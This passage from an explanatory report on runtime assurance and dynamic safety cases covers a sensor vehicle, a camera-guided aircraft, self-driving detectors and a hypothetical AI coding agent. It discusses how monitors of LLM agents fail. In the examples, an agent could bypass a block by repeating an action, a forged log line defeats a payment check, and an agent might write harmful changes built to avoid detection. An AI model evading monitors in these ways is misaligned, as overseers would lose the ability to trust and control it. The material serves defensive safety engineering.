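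The time needed for a recheck grows exponentially with the size of the system, and Calinescu and colleagues consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. Using six sensors instead of three would already produce 1,323 configurations at the same 21 speeds. The vehicle must stop after 2 seconds without an answer, so slow verification would itself start to trigger the fallback.

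### An aircraft that steers by camera

ENTRUST's engineers could describe how each sensor behaves. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) point out that such a description is often unavailable for a system with a learned component. Their example is an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway using a wing-mounted camera. A neural network with more than two million adjustable parameters estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and a conventional controller steers.

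The claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline. Asaadi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 37,000 images from a flight simulator, which also recorded the aircraft's true position. The model, a dynamic Bayesian network, combines the neural network's estimates with the image itself, a detector for unusual images and the aircraft's recent movement. The output is a probability for each possible position. With $d$ as the true distance from the centreline, the claim fails if

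$$\Pr(|d| \geq 2\text{ m}) \geq 0.3$$

The model also forecasts the position over the next 2 seconds, roughly how long an aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the limit. Depending on the result, the aircraft continues, slows down or stops. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), which describes similar commands, explains that slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives more time, in which the position estimate may improve and avoid some unnecessary stops.

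Asaadi and colleagues compared the Bayesian model with the neural network's own estimates in simulated conditions that were new to both. The table shows monitor recall (the share of real violations that each detected) and the share of safe positions that the Bayesian model accepted. Network A had trained on afternoon images in clear and overcast weather, and network B only on images in clear weather.

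| Network and test conditions | Recall of the neural network | Recall of the Bayesian model | Safe positions accepted by the Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| A, clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| A, overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| B, overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 80% |
| B, clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 98% |

Under an overcast sky, network B missed almost every violation. The Bayesian model caught almost all of them but also rejected a fifth of the safe positions. This is a strong case for a separate check on a learned component, although the Bayesian model still missed one violation in five in the last row of the table.

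The 30% threshold came from engineering judgement, as a compromise between running off the runway and stopping too often. It may be a poor choice for unfamiliar conditions. The model divides the runway's width into nine intervals, two of them outside the 2-metre limit. Asaadi and colleagues designed it to spread the probability evenly across these intervals when the data look unlike anything it was built on, which they regarded as an advantage. But an even spread puts only 2/9, or 22%, outside the limit. That is below the threshold, so the claim would still stand even if the model gave no information about where the aircraft is.

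During taxiing, software updates only the probability and the aircraft's response. Asaadi and colleagues prefer to change the written argument between missions, because its main purpose is to convince people.

### Reopening a claim

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that would connect these live checks with later repairs to the argument. Its example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a higher one.

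Engineers would attach two kinds of monitor to the claims. An assumption monitor checks something the design assumes about the sensors or control software. If the assumption fails, software marks the claim as reopened and attaches the log. A confidence monitor scores a claim numerically and reopens the claim if its score falls below a minimum, such as 0.95. After an update or a persistent alert, engineers would sort the reopened claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then prioritize repairs by importance to safety and the cost of new evidence. Software could rerun a model check that takes little compute, while people would review the difficult cases.

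So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part for use before deployment. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, their plugin reruns PRISM and regenerates the corresponding argument. The engineer still has to insert the labels for the monitors by hand, and the monitors are future work. The framework is a plausible design for live updating, but no results yet show that it works.

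### Rechecking evidence and rechecking reasoning

All this automation reruns checks that people wrote in advance. If a check passes, the current evidence meets the stated criterion. People still have to judge whether the criterion matches the claim and whether the claim supports the conclusion above it.

The robot in the nuclear store shows how easily a criterion can miss its claim. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one of their formulas as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode:

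$$P_{\geq 1}\,[\,F\,(\text{radiation} = \text{warning} \;\land\; \text{mode} = \text{Caution})\,]$$

But $F$ means "at some point", so the formula requires only that the robot is certain to be in Caution mode during a warning at least once. A robot that ignored the first warning and obeyed the second would satisfy it. PRISM could therefore return "true", and the plugin could generate an argument, even though the plain-English claim was false.

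ENTRUST has a milder version of the same problem. The written requirement is at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres, but the formula concerns only the expected (average) number. The vehicle could take 15 on one stretch and 25 on the next, which would satisfy the formula but not the written requirement. This difference hardly matters for a salinity survey, but it would matter for a limit on harmful code changes.

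Software can check some of the reasoning. Wei and colleagues translate the argument into the language of Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs and can find claims that still lack support. Isabelle cannot judge whether a piece of evidence is a good reason for a claim in ordinary language. For example, if the company repeated the coding agent's trial with planted changes every night, it would have newer results but would still not know whether they apply to the agent's own changes.

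Even ENTRUST, which produces a new version of the argument for each configuration, always uses the same template to connect the configuration and results to the top claim. The advantage is that a reviewer can examine the template once, and software can then deal with evidence that goes out of date. That may be most of what is needed for a vehicle with a known set of sensors and a few kinds of fault. It would not be enough for a coding agent that gains internet access, because its safety argument would need new claims as well as new results.

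### Why there is no equivalent model of a language model

ENTRUST is only as accurate as its model of the system. The model of each of the vehicle's sensors has seven states and a few numbers, including the sensor's measurement rate and the probability that a measurement is accurate. In the example, the controller receives updates only about the rate. If silt made a sensor less accurate without slowing it down, PRISM would keep using the old probability, and software would add a passing result to the argument.

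A large language model has no comparable description that is practical to check, even though its parameters specify the computation exactly. PRISM can only analyse models with a manageable set of states, and each state must contain everything that affects what happens next. For a language model, this includes all the text it has received so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are $10^{50}$ possible inputs of just ten fragments. The requirement must also be a precise condition on those states, such as "at most 120 joules". Nobody has managed to define "this code change is harmful" in the same way.

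A company could follow Asaadi and colleagues instead and fit a rough model to data. Suppose that a share $h$ of the coding agent's changes are harmful and that the reviewers and the monitor catch a share $c$ of those. The share of all changes that are harmful and reach the product is

$$h(1 - c)$$

If $h$ is 1% and $c$ is 98%, this is 2 in 10,000. Software could recalculate it whenever the company changed its review process, but $h$ and $c$ are hard to measure. The flight simulator recorded the aircraft's true position for every image, so the researchers could count the violations that their model missed. The company has no such record for the agent's real changes and knows only about the harmful ones that somebody found. New instructions could quickly change both numbers, and $c$ could be much lower if the agent wrote changes to avoid detection.

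ENTRUST's approach is more promising for the ordinary software around the language model. The sandbox's network settings, for instance, are a finite list of rules, so after every change a program could search them for any permitted route from the agent to the systems that customers use. This would support sub-claim 1 without predicting the agent's behaviour. It would still rely on the sandbox enforcing its settings, much as ENTRUST relies on the vehicle working as designed. If the agent is good at finding flaws in software, separate evidence is needed that the sandbox does enforce them.

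## Choosing what to monitor from the argument's claims

People have to decide what the software should check while an AI system is running. A company could log thousands of facts about an AI agent, from its response times to the files it deletes, but most would be irrelevant to its safety. Rushby proposed using the safety argument to choose what to monitor. Engineers who work on self-driving cars do this by asking what would show each of the argument's claims to be false.

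### Safety performance indicators

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) is the third edition of UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard requires developers to attach safety performance indicators (SPIs) to claims in their safety case. An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, and if the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. A claim can also fail while its SPI stays within the threshold.

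*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a blog post, distinguishes SPIs from ordinary performance metrics. How smoothly a car takes corners matters to passengers and might correlate with crashes, but it is an SPI only if a claim in the safety case depends on it. An SPI also needs a threshold that accounts for the rest of the system. For example, whether a camera can acceptably miss 1% of objects depends on what the car's other sensors detect. For the imaginary coding agent, the share of harmful changes that get past review could be an SPI, while the share of bugs it fixes is an ordinary metric.

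An SPI also differs from a monitor that stops the car. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. When a car has such an incident, only the records of the whole fleet can show whether it was the one that the case allowed for or part of a trend.

Denney and Pai therefore specify how much operation each count covers. Their indicator for an aircraft that steers by camera allows at most one runway overrun in a million taxi operations. If a tenth of those operations take place in one set of conditions, such as a wet runway at dusk, they suggest a limit of one overrun in 100,000 for those conditions. But that limit would use up the allowance for the full million, so the other 900,000 operations would have to have no overruns.

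Overruns and collisions are lagging indicators, which record harm or failure after it has happened. Leading indicators, such as unexpected fail-safe activations and pedestrians missed by a single sensor, are meant to change earlier. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, which is sensible because operators can gradually relax their safeguards for a long time before the first accident. But choosing a leading indicator means guessing that a measurement predicts harm, so the standard strongly recommends comparing the predictions with later outcomes and recalibrating.

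### From a doubt to a trigger

UL 4600 gives many examples of SPIs but doesn't derive them from a particular safety case. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, describe a method for doing so. Engineers go through the argument element by element and write down a challenge to each one, in other words a possible defeater. They then describe the counter-evidence, meaning what people would observe in operation if the challenge were true. For each item of counter-evidence they specify what to monitor, how to judge the readings, and the trigger at which someone must respond. Four of their examples concern the software that detects objects for a self-driving car:

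| Part of the argument | Challenge | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software meets its safety requirement. | It performs worse on the road than the requirement allows. | Pedestrians missed across the fleet per 1,000 miles | 10% above the rate in tests |
| The test cases cover the operating context. | The real context differs from the predicted one. | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the test data |
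| The test vehicle represents the real one. | Someone has changed the vehicle since. | Reports of changes to sensors or processors | Notice of any modification |
| The development process was sound. | The car is running different software. | The software version | A version that nobody approved |

The 10% trigger is deliberately early. In the example, the software did comfortably better in tests than required, so a rate 10% worse would still meet the requirement. But it would show that the road differs from the tests in some way the engineers had not expected.

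When a trigger fires, engineers trace which branches of the argument it affects, then either rebut the counter-evidence or act on it. They might rebut it by showing that other sensors still detect the pedestrians, or that the trigger itself was wrong, and they add the rebuttal to the argument so that reviewers can see it. If they act, they may lower the fleet's speed, keep it out of certain places or ground it, and the top claim of the safety case must then state the restriction. This is more lenient than UL 4600's definition, under which a violation falsifies the claim outright. The leniency is sensible because measurements can be wrong, but it gives a company that wants to keep its cars on the road an obvious way to explain away bad readings.

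The method's main advantage is that a reviewer can check the list of claims to see which have no monitor. It still covers only the challenges that somebody thought of. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrated the method with a simplified example and left the question of how well the resulting monitors work to later case studies.

### Indicators that test the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues point out that the belief that SPIs keep a safety case valid is itself a safety argument, which developers usually leave unstated. They break this argument into three claims: the developers have defined enough SPIs, they collect and analyse violations in time, and they respond effectively. Each claim has sub-claims. For example, having enough SPIs requires lagging indicators for every kind of loss or near miss, leading indicators that give enough warning, and coverage of all the important parts of the safety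 case.

They then challenge their own argument in the same way as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy. In an open environment, perhaps no set of SPIs is sufficient. A leading indicator may give a warning that comes too late, or engineers may fail to find the cause of a violation. For these challenges they propose eight meta-SPIs, which monitor how well the SPIs are working. Applied to the coding agent, some of them would fire in situations like these:

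- A harmful change damages the live product although every SPI lower in the argument was within its threshold. The company needs more or better SPIs.
- The same SPI is violated again before engineers have finished analysing the previous violation. They are falling behind and need to restrict the agent now.
- Engineers investigate a violation and find no conclusive cause. They need more detailed logs.
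- The company restricts the agent's permissions and the violations continue. The restrictions are too weak.

These take little work to add because they mostly reuse records that a company with SPIs would already keep. But the first one can trigger only if somebody notices the damage, so a company that never discovers its losses would have a perfect score on it. Ratiu and colleagues call the set incomplete and had not yet tried it on a real fleet.

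### Three claims about the coding agent

In theory, the same method works for an AI agent. For example, the coding agent's safety case needs the claims that the agent runs in the approved context, that its safeguards are active, and that its harmful actions are rare.

The first claim fails if someone has widened access. The counter-evidence would be a contractor's login, say, or traffic to an unlisted address. Safeguards may be switched off, or still running but worse than they were, in which case known harmful changes would get past them. The claim about rarity fails if more harmful changes reach the product than the safety case assumed, and the counter-evidence is the damage they do there. With invented thresholds, this gives:

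| Claim | Indicator and threshold for a violation | Data source | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs in the approved context. | Any session with an unapproved user, tool or connection | Login records and the sandbox's traffic log, compared with the approved lists | An approved engineer pastes in a client's code or a file with hidden instructions. |
| The safeguards are active. | Reviewers and monitor together miss 3 or more of 40 planted harmful changes in a month | The list of planted changes and the review records | The agent's own harmful changes may be harder to spot. |
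| Harmful actions are rare. | More than 2 known harmful changes per 10,000 in the product | Incident reports and security audits | Nobody has found the harm yet. |

The threshold for the safeguards shows why engineers can't simply copy the numbers from cars. In the original trial the reviewers and the monitor missed 2% of planted changes. A trigger 10% above that would be 2.2%, and a single miss in 40 is already 2.5%. Even if nothing had changed since the trial, the alarm would go off in about 55% of months. A large fleet produces enough data for a margin of 10% to mean something, but 40 samples do not. If $m$ is the true share of misses, the probability of three or more is

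$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{40}{k} m^k (1-m)^{40-k}$$

At $m$ = 2% this is about 5%, so false alarms would be rare. If the safeguards deteriorated until they missed 10%, the indicator would register a violation in about 78% of months, so detecting the deterioration might take two months or more. Planting more changes would help, but would take more of the reviewers' time.

The third indicator is noisier. If the true rate were exactly 2 in 10,000, chance alone would push the count for 10,000 changes above 2 about a third of the time, so a violation should prompt an investigation but isn't enough to show that the true rate is too high. It is also a lagging indicator, so it could be paired with a leading one, such as the number of the agent's changes that the monitor flags. A fall in that number could mean that the agent is behaving better or that the monitor has become worse. If the monitor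 still catches as many of the planted changes as before, better behaviour is the more likely explanation, though not a certain one.

UL 4600 also requires developers to record which configuration each SPI reading came from. For the coding agent, this would mean storing the model version, instructions and tool list with every result. Otherwise, good results from the old model could be mistaken for evidence about the new one.

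### Rules about sequences of actions

The indicators above count individual events, but some harm is visible only in the order of events. Deleting a folder, for example, is routine if an engineer has just approved it but alarming otherwise. Runtime verification can check the order of events by using software to compare what happens in a running system with a precise rule. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that this suits language models because it treats the model as opaque and checks only its observable behavior.

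Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules for agents that use tools. One of their examples requires the agent to follow every search with a citation:

$$G(\text{search} \rightarrow F\,\text{cite})$$

$G$ means "always" and $F$ means "at some later point". Software cannot declare this rule broken until the agent has finished, because the agent might still provide the citation. If a rule concerns only the past, such as "no deletion without earlier approval", software can check it before each action and block any action that would break it. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked rule-breaking actions and sent the agent a warning, five of seven models followed their procedures better. However, an agent could get past the block by repeating the same action.

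*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that simple yes-or-no logic about past events can express order and deadlines but not a rate over a moving time window. Software can therefore use this logic to check the claim "no deletion without approval", but it needs a method that can count to check the claim "harmful actions are rare".

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, tests rules on an agent that responds to computer incidents. Before it repairs anything, it must have had approval within the last 6 steps and made a checkpoint (a saved state) within the last 3:

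$$\text{repair} \Rightarrow O_{\leq 6}\,\text{approval} \land O_{\leq 3}\,\text{checkpoint}$$

Here $O_{\leq k}$ means "at most $k$ steps ago". A second monitor reads the text and destination of the agent's outgoing reports. Ferrando ran 7 scripted sequences containing 6 unsafe requests and 28 safe ones. All 6 unsafe requests went through without monitors, 2 went through with either monitor alone, and none went through with both. The monitors never blocked a safe request. The experiment shows that the two monitors complement each other, but because a script rather than a language model chose the actions, it doesn't measure how often a real agent would break the rules or find a way round them.

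The rules also depend on conditions they cannot check. An approval has to come from a trusted record, because an agent's statement that it has approval doesn't prove that it does. The record must also identify the right task. When Ferrando removed the incident labels, approval for one incident let through a report about another. Every action has to pass through the monitored channel, or the agent can act unchecked. Events that seem irrelevant have to stay in the log, because the rule measures an approval's age in steps, and deleting events makes an old approval look recent. In *MENTOR* (2026), a similar system, a language model translates tasks and some tool outputs into the facts that the rules use, so translation mistakes can make a correct rule give a wrong answer.

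*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how poor records can weaken monitoring. The researchers applied five general rules to recordings of agents from existing security tests. The rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks, but also nearly 30% of harmless runs. Because the recordings rarely included approvals, the rule "no payment without approval" effectively prohibited all payments. On banking tasks, this flagged almost every attack and most of the legitimate work. Rules that also checked where a payee's details came from were better at telling the two apart, but the researchers defeated a simple version of this check in nearly every case by adding a single false line to the record. Tying the details to the lookup that had produced them stopped this particular attack.

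A company that uses these results in a safety case also has to work out which claims they affect. Ferrando distinguishes attempts from completed actions, which can bear on different claims. If the coding agent tries to delete a database and the monitor blocks it, the blocked attempt supports the claim that the safeguards are active but counts against any claim that the agent would not try to delete one. A log that records only "violation: blocked" doesn't show which claims to revisit.

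Researchers on agent monitoring seldom make that connection. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and related autonomous systems. They conclude that most papers on monitoring specify local safeguards without linking them to requirements, simulation results and an assurance argument. This is their interpretation rather than a count, but their figures are consistent with it. They classed 58 papers as contributing runtime monitors and 31 as contributing assurance cases. None of those 31 was among the 105 papers mainly about agents' behaviour or the 47 mainly about groups of agents. One reviewer did all the screening, and the review stops at March 2026. In the newer experiments described here, researchers also chose their rules to suit the actions or tasks rather than deriving them from a safety case.

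### When nobody knows the right answer

An indicator that measures errors needs a way to recognise them. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach an SPI to software that detects traffic cones. In each camera frame, their monitor divides the number of missed cones by the number within range, and a result of 0.5 or more is a violation. It then counts violations over 10 frames to update confidence in the claim. The monitor can identify missed cones because the car drives in a simulator, which, like the one in the taxiing study, records the right answers, known as ground truth. A car on a real road has no such record, so another sensor, a passenger or someone labelling the video later has to identify any pedestrian it failed to detect.

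The operator of a deployed chatbot is usually worse off. Suppose the claim is that the chatbot rarely recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. The operator has the text of the conversation, but may not know the user's weight, what other medicines they take or what they did next. The operator can count complaints, low ratings and warnings from a second AI model that reads the answers, but these are all proxies, or indirect measures, of how often the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. Users who believe a wrong answer don't complain about it, and the second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

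Some claims about AI systems have a ground truth that is easy to obtain. A company can check whether the monitor ran and which tools the agent had. Code is also easier to judge than medical advice, because engineers can run it. Ground truth is hardest to obtain for claims about harm, which matter most.

Expert audits of randomly chosen cases can supply some of the missing answers. If, as before, 1% of the coding agent's changes are harmful and 2 in 10,000 are harmful and get past the safeguards, experts who examine 200 changes that have already reached the product will find nothing harmful about 96% of the time. They would have to examine 5,000 to expect a single case. Auditing changes before review is more practical, because 200 of them should include about two harmful ones. This gives a rough estimate of how often the agent makes harmful changes, but two cases are far too few to test whether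 the safeguards catch 98% of them. The company would still have to rely on planted changes for that figure.

Even perfect ground truth doesn't help if the system had no chance to fail. Herd and Heinemann's monitor counts a frame with no cones in range as a success, so a long drive on an empty road would raise confidence in the detector even though it had nothing to detect. The equivalent for the coding agent would be counting a month of correcting spelling mistakes as evidence that it handles passwords safely.

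## Revising confidence in a claim as operating data arrive

A safety performance indicator gives a yes-or-no answer about its claim, even though the results behind that answer can be strong or weak. The safety case for a coding agent is weaker if reviewers miss ten harmful changes in 40 than if they miss one. Several research groups therefore assign a number to a claim, or to the safeguard it describes, and use software to revise that number as results come in. The calculations take a few lines of code, but it is much harder to decide which results to combine and what the final number means.

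### Updating the probability of an accident

Denney and Pai apply Bayesian statistics, which combines an earlier estimate with new data, to an aircraft that steers by camera. In their risk model, threats, such as runway markings that the camera cannot see, may lead to a hazard (the aircraft strays too far from the centreline) and then to an accident (it runs off the side of the runway). Safeguards, which they call barriers, can break this chain of events. Each event has a probability, and each barrier has an integrity, which is the probability that it works when needed.

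One barrier stops the aircraft from relying on its neural network when the network's position estimates become untrustworthy. If the barrier passes $y_0$ of $n_0$ tests before deployment, these results give the prior, the estimate that operating data will revise. It takes the form of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. If the barrier then works in $y_1$ of $n_1$ operations, the mean of the revised distribution is

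$$\frac{y_0 + y_1}{n_0 + n_1}$$

In the example, the barrier passes 24 of 32 flight tests, so the prior mean is 75%. The operator then wants aircraft to clear the runway sooner and lets them drift further before the barrier acts. Over the next ten operations, the barrier fails four times by the original standard, and its estimated integrity drops to 30/42, or 71%. Denney and Pai keep counting by the original standard because counting by the relaxed one would hide the effect of the change.

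The four failures also suggest that the camera loses sight of the markings more often than expected. The estimate for that event rises from 10 in 200 operations (5%) to 14 in 210 (6.7%). With both changes, the model's probability of an accident goes from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000, and the risk ratio, which is the revised probability divided by the approved one, is

$$\frac{2.39}{1.60} \approx 1.49$$

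Aviation authorities sort risks into broad categories, and this one is still "low", so checking only the category would miss the 50% increase. If the operator then also delays emergency braking, the probability reaches about 24 in 100,000, which is roughly 15 times the approved level and above the safety target, even though no aircraft has yet left the runway. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margins practical drift and suggest detecting it by fitting a trend line to the risk ratio.

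The example counts the other six operations inconsistently. It treats them as successes for the barrier, which implies that the aircraft needed the barrier each time, but also as operations in which the camera could see the markings well, which implies that the aircraft didn't need it. If the aircraft needed the barrier only four times, the barrier failed every time and its integrity should be 24/36, or 67%. If the aircraft needed it all ten times, the estimate for hidden markings should be 20/210, or 9.5%. Either correction makes the increase in risk larger. The numbers are only illustrative, but a real monitoring system could easily make the same mistake, because logs often record that nothing went wrong without recording whether anything could have gone wrong.

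The prototype software also passes only the means through the risk model, so it would calculate the same risk from 24 successes in 32 tests as from 2,400 in 3,200.

For the imaginary coding agent, the formula lowers the estimated catch rate only slightly, from 98% to 96.3%. The reviewers and the monitor caught 196 of 200 planted changes, and an audit then found that they had caught 35 of the first 40 harmful changes in real use, which gives a combined 231 out of 240. But the formula is correct only if the catch rate is the same for both kinds of change. If it really were 98% for both, the reviewers and the monitor would miss five or more out of 40 only about once in 850 audits. It is much more likely that the agent's own harmful changes are harder to spot, a possibility included as a defeater in the original safety case.

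### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An estimate of 50% could come from 500 successes and 500 failures, or from no data at all. Subjective logic distinguishes the two by dividing confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd and Heinemann calculate them from $r$ successes and $s$ failures:

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W} \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W} \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

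$W$ is the prior weight, usually 2, and a larger value makes uncertainty shrink more slowly. With no data, uncertainty is 1. With 500 successes and 500 failures, belief and disbelief are both 0.499 and uncertainty is 0.002. To get a single probability, engineers add a share of the uncertainty, usually half, to the belief.

Before deployment, the traffic-cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These results give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. Such low uncertainty is justified only if the test images represent real roads well, and Herd and Heinemann did not want to assume that. They therefore raised the uncertainty by hand, which also gives new data more influence. If they had raised it to 0.1, for example, the 2,440 test results would have carried the same weight as 18 observations.

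Suppose that during operation, two of the ten camera frames in a window are violations, meaning that the detector missed at least half the cones in range in each. Cumulative fusion, the standard way to combine independent evidence in subjective logic, adds the new counts to the earlier ones, and belief in the claim hardly changes.

Herd and Heinemann wanted a stronger reaction, because a violation may require prompt action while a clean window is only weak evidence of safety. After fusion they apply a penalty, the refuting challenger, from Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*. It moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. They describe the amount as proportional to the belief that the indicator is violated, which is the disbelief in the window's own result. In the simplest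 version, the penalty moves exactly that share:

$$b' = b\,(1 - d_{\text{window}}) \qquad d' = d + b\,d_{\text{window}} \qquad u' = u$$

With the original test counts and no added uncertainty, the example window gives:

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim before the window | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Window (8 clean frames, 2 violations) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Claim after adding the counts | 0.955 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
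| Claim after the penalty | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.001 |

The detector then needs about 7,560 clean frames in a row to bring belief back to 0.95. If the engineers had first raised the uncertainty to 0.1, belief would have fallen further, to 0.70, but would have recovered after only 150 clean frames. This manual adjustment therefore makes the alarm about fifty times shorter.

In the driving simulator, the method behaved as intended. Belief dropped when the detector missed several cones, probably because something blocked the camera's view, and then recovered slowly. Belief rose in a scenario without violations. Some uncertainty remained after a short night-time drive because it produced little data. These scenarios illustrate the formula, but none tests whether claims with higher belief are more often true.

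### What the penalised number means

Herd and Heinemann say that the update is not Bayesian. With the simple version of the penalty, the result departs from a probability because it depends on the order in which the evidence arrives. In the window with two violations and 7,560 clean frames, belief ends at 0.95 if the violations come first and at 0.82 if they come last. Plain counting gives 0.99 in either order.

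The length of the window also affects belief, even when the detector stays the same. For example, if 100 frames contain two violations close together, belief ends at about 0.80 when the frames are divided into windows of ten, and at about 0.94 when they are treated as a single window.

Over a long enough period, the penalty would push belief towards zero at any steady rate of violations, however low. Suppose exactly one frame in every 100 is a violation. After 10,000 frames belief would be about 0.09, although 99% of the frames were clean. Each violation removes a twelfth of the belief built up so far, while the next 99 clean frames restore less and less as the record grows.

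The number can also be too high. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never violate the indicator, because the threshold is half. Belief would rise towards 1 even though the share of cones found had fallen from 96% to 60%. The test results count cones and the windows count frames, so adding them gives a figure that is not a valid rate for either.

The penalised belief is better treated as an alarm level than as a probability. Herd and Heinemann suggest that operators could escalate when disbelief passes a threshold, and wait for a drop to persist before making changes that would be hard to reverse and repeat. This seems reasonable, provided nobody reads a belief of 0.80 as a one-in-five chance that the claim is false.

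### Counting each situation separately

The methods above treat all results as evidence about one failure rate, so a month of correcting spelling mistakes could raise confidence that a coding agent handles passwords safely. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating context into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate count for each. If the system is unsure which situation it is in, software divides the result between the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. A failure when rain is 80% likely adds 0.8 failures to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

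They first tried this in a simulation with eight situations whose failure rates they had set themselves. After 5,000 cycles the estimates were close to the true rates, with more uncertainty for situations that had rarely come up. They then applied the method to a detector that looks for people in photographs taken from cars:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
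|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall figure does not show that the detector missed most of the people in fog. Only 22 people were in fog, but if the results were independent, a detector that usually found 65% of people would find five or fewer of 22 only about once in 16,000 samples. The results may not be independent, because several people in the same photograph count as separate results. Weighting the situations gave the same overall estimate as pooling, 65%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty.

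Where data are scarce, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. The test images included one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method estimates that the detector finds 33% of such trucks, with an uncertainty of 0.67. Because the detector had no successes, belief is zero and the whole 33% comes from the assumed base rate of 50%. The uncertainty is more useful, because engineers can see from it that they need more photographs of trucks in fog.

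This works only if software identifies the situation correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the estimate for fog rose, and even a small share of misfiled results had a visible effect. The number of situations also doubles with each yes-or-no feature, so ten features give 1,024. A situation that nobody defined has no count.

Keeping separate counts for each type of task would stop the coding agent's spelling corrections from raising confidence that it handles passwords safely. Someone would still have to classify the tasks, which is harder than recognising fog, because a request to fix a typo may lead the agent to open a file full of passwords.

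### The dispute over numerical confidence

Denney and Pai's figures estimate how often something happens, so engineers can compare them with later counts. A number for confidence in a whole argument is harder to check. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods for calculating such a number. Where they could, they reproduced each method's published example and then changed the inputs to see whether the result stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the methods. Of the other three, two had no example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and one had an example unsuitable for this test.

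Many of the counterexamples depend on averaging. If 19 of 20 sub-claims have high confidence and one has almost none, the average stays high, even if that one concerns a deadly hazard. The result can also depend on how engineers divide the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, restate an example with two sub-claims at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller sub-claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. In another example, confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 85% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system is safe falls only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

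The evidence for the methods was thin. Most papers offered a single worked example with a plausible result. One reported an experiment with 31 master's students, apparently using the same data to set and test the method's parameters. In another, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate, which measures their opinion of the method rather than its accuracy. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system may go into service. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour.

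Bloomfield and Rushby reply that confidence should be calculated last. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, people first look for defeaters and resolve them or accept them as minor. They then check that the argument is logically sound, and calculate confidence only if it is, so they would never calculate it for an argument with one hopeless sub-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example with the ten sub-claims contrived, because ten small test campaigns deserve less confidence individually than one large campaign. For the list of hazards, they multiply confidence in the sub-claims by confidence that the list is complete, so 90% times 0.01% gives 0.009%. They also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers, as when officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

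Bloomfield and Rushby's approach works well for deciding whether to release a system. They acknowledge that their calculation is not very sensitive to one weak sub-claim among many, so they rely on a human check beforehand to protect against this. In operation, software may revise the numbers every few seconds, while people repeat that check every few months at best. A sub-claim that was sound at release could fail between checks and barely change the overall figure. Any software that updates the numbers therefore also needs a minimum for each sub-claim, and a rule that stops it from reporting an overall figure when any sub-claim falls below its minimum. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes the related point that when threats emerge after deployment, people need a quick way to investigate new defeaters, starting with the most significant.

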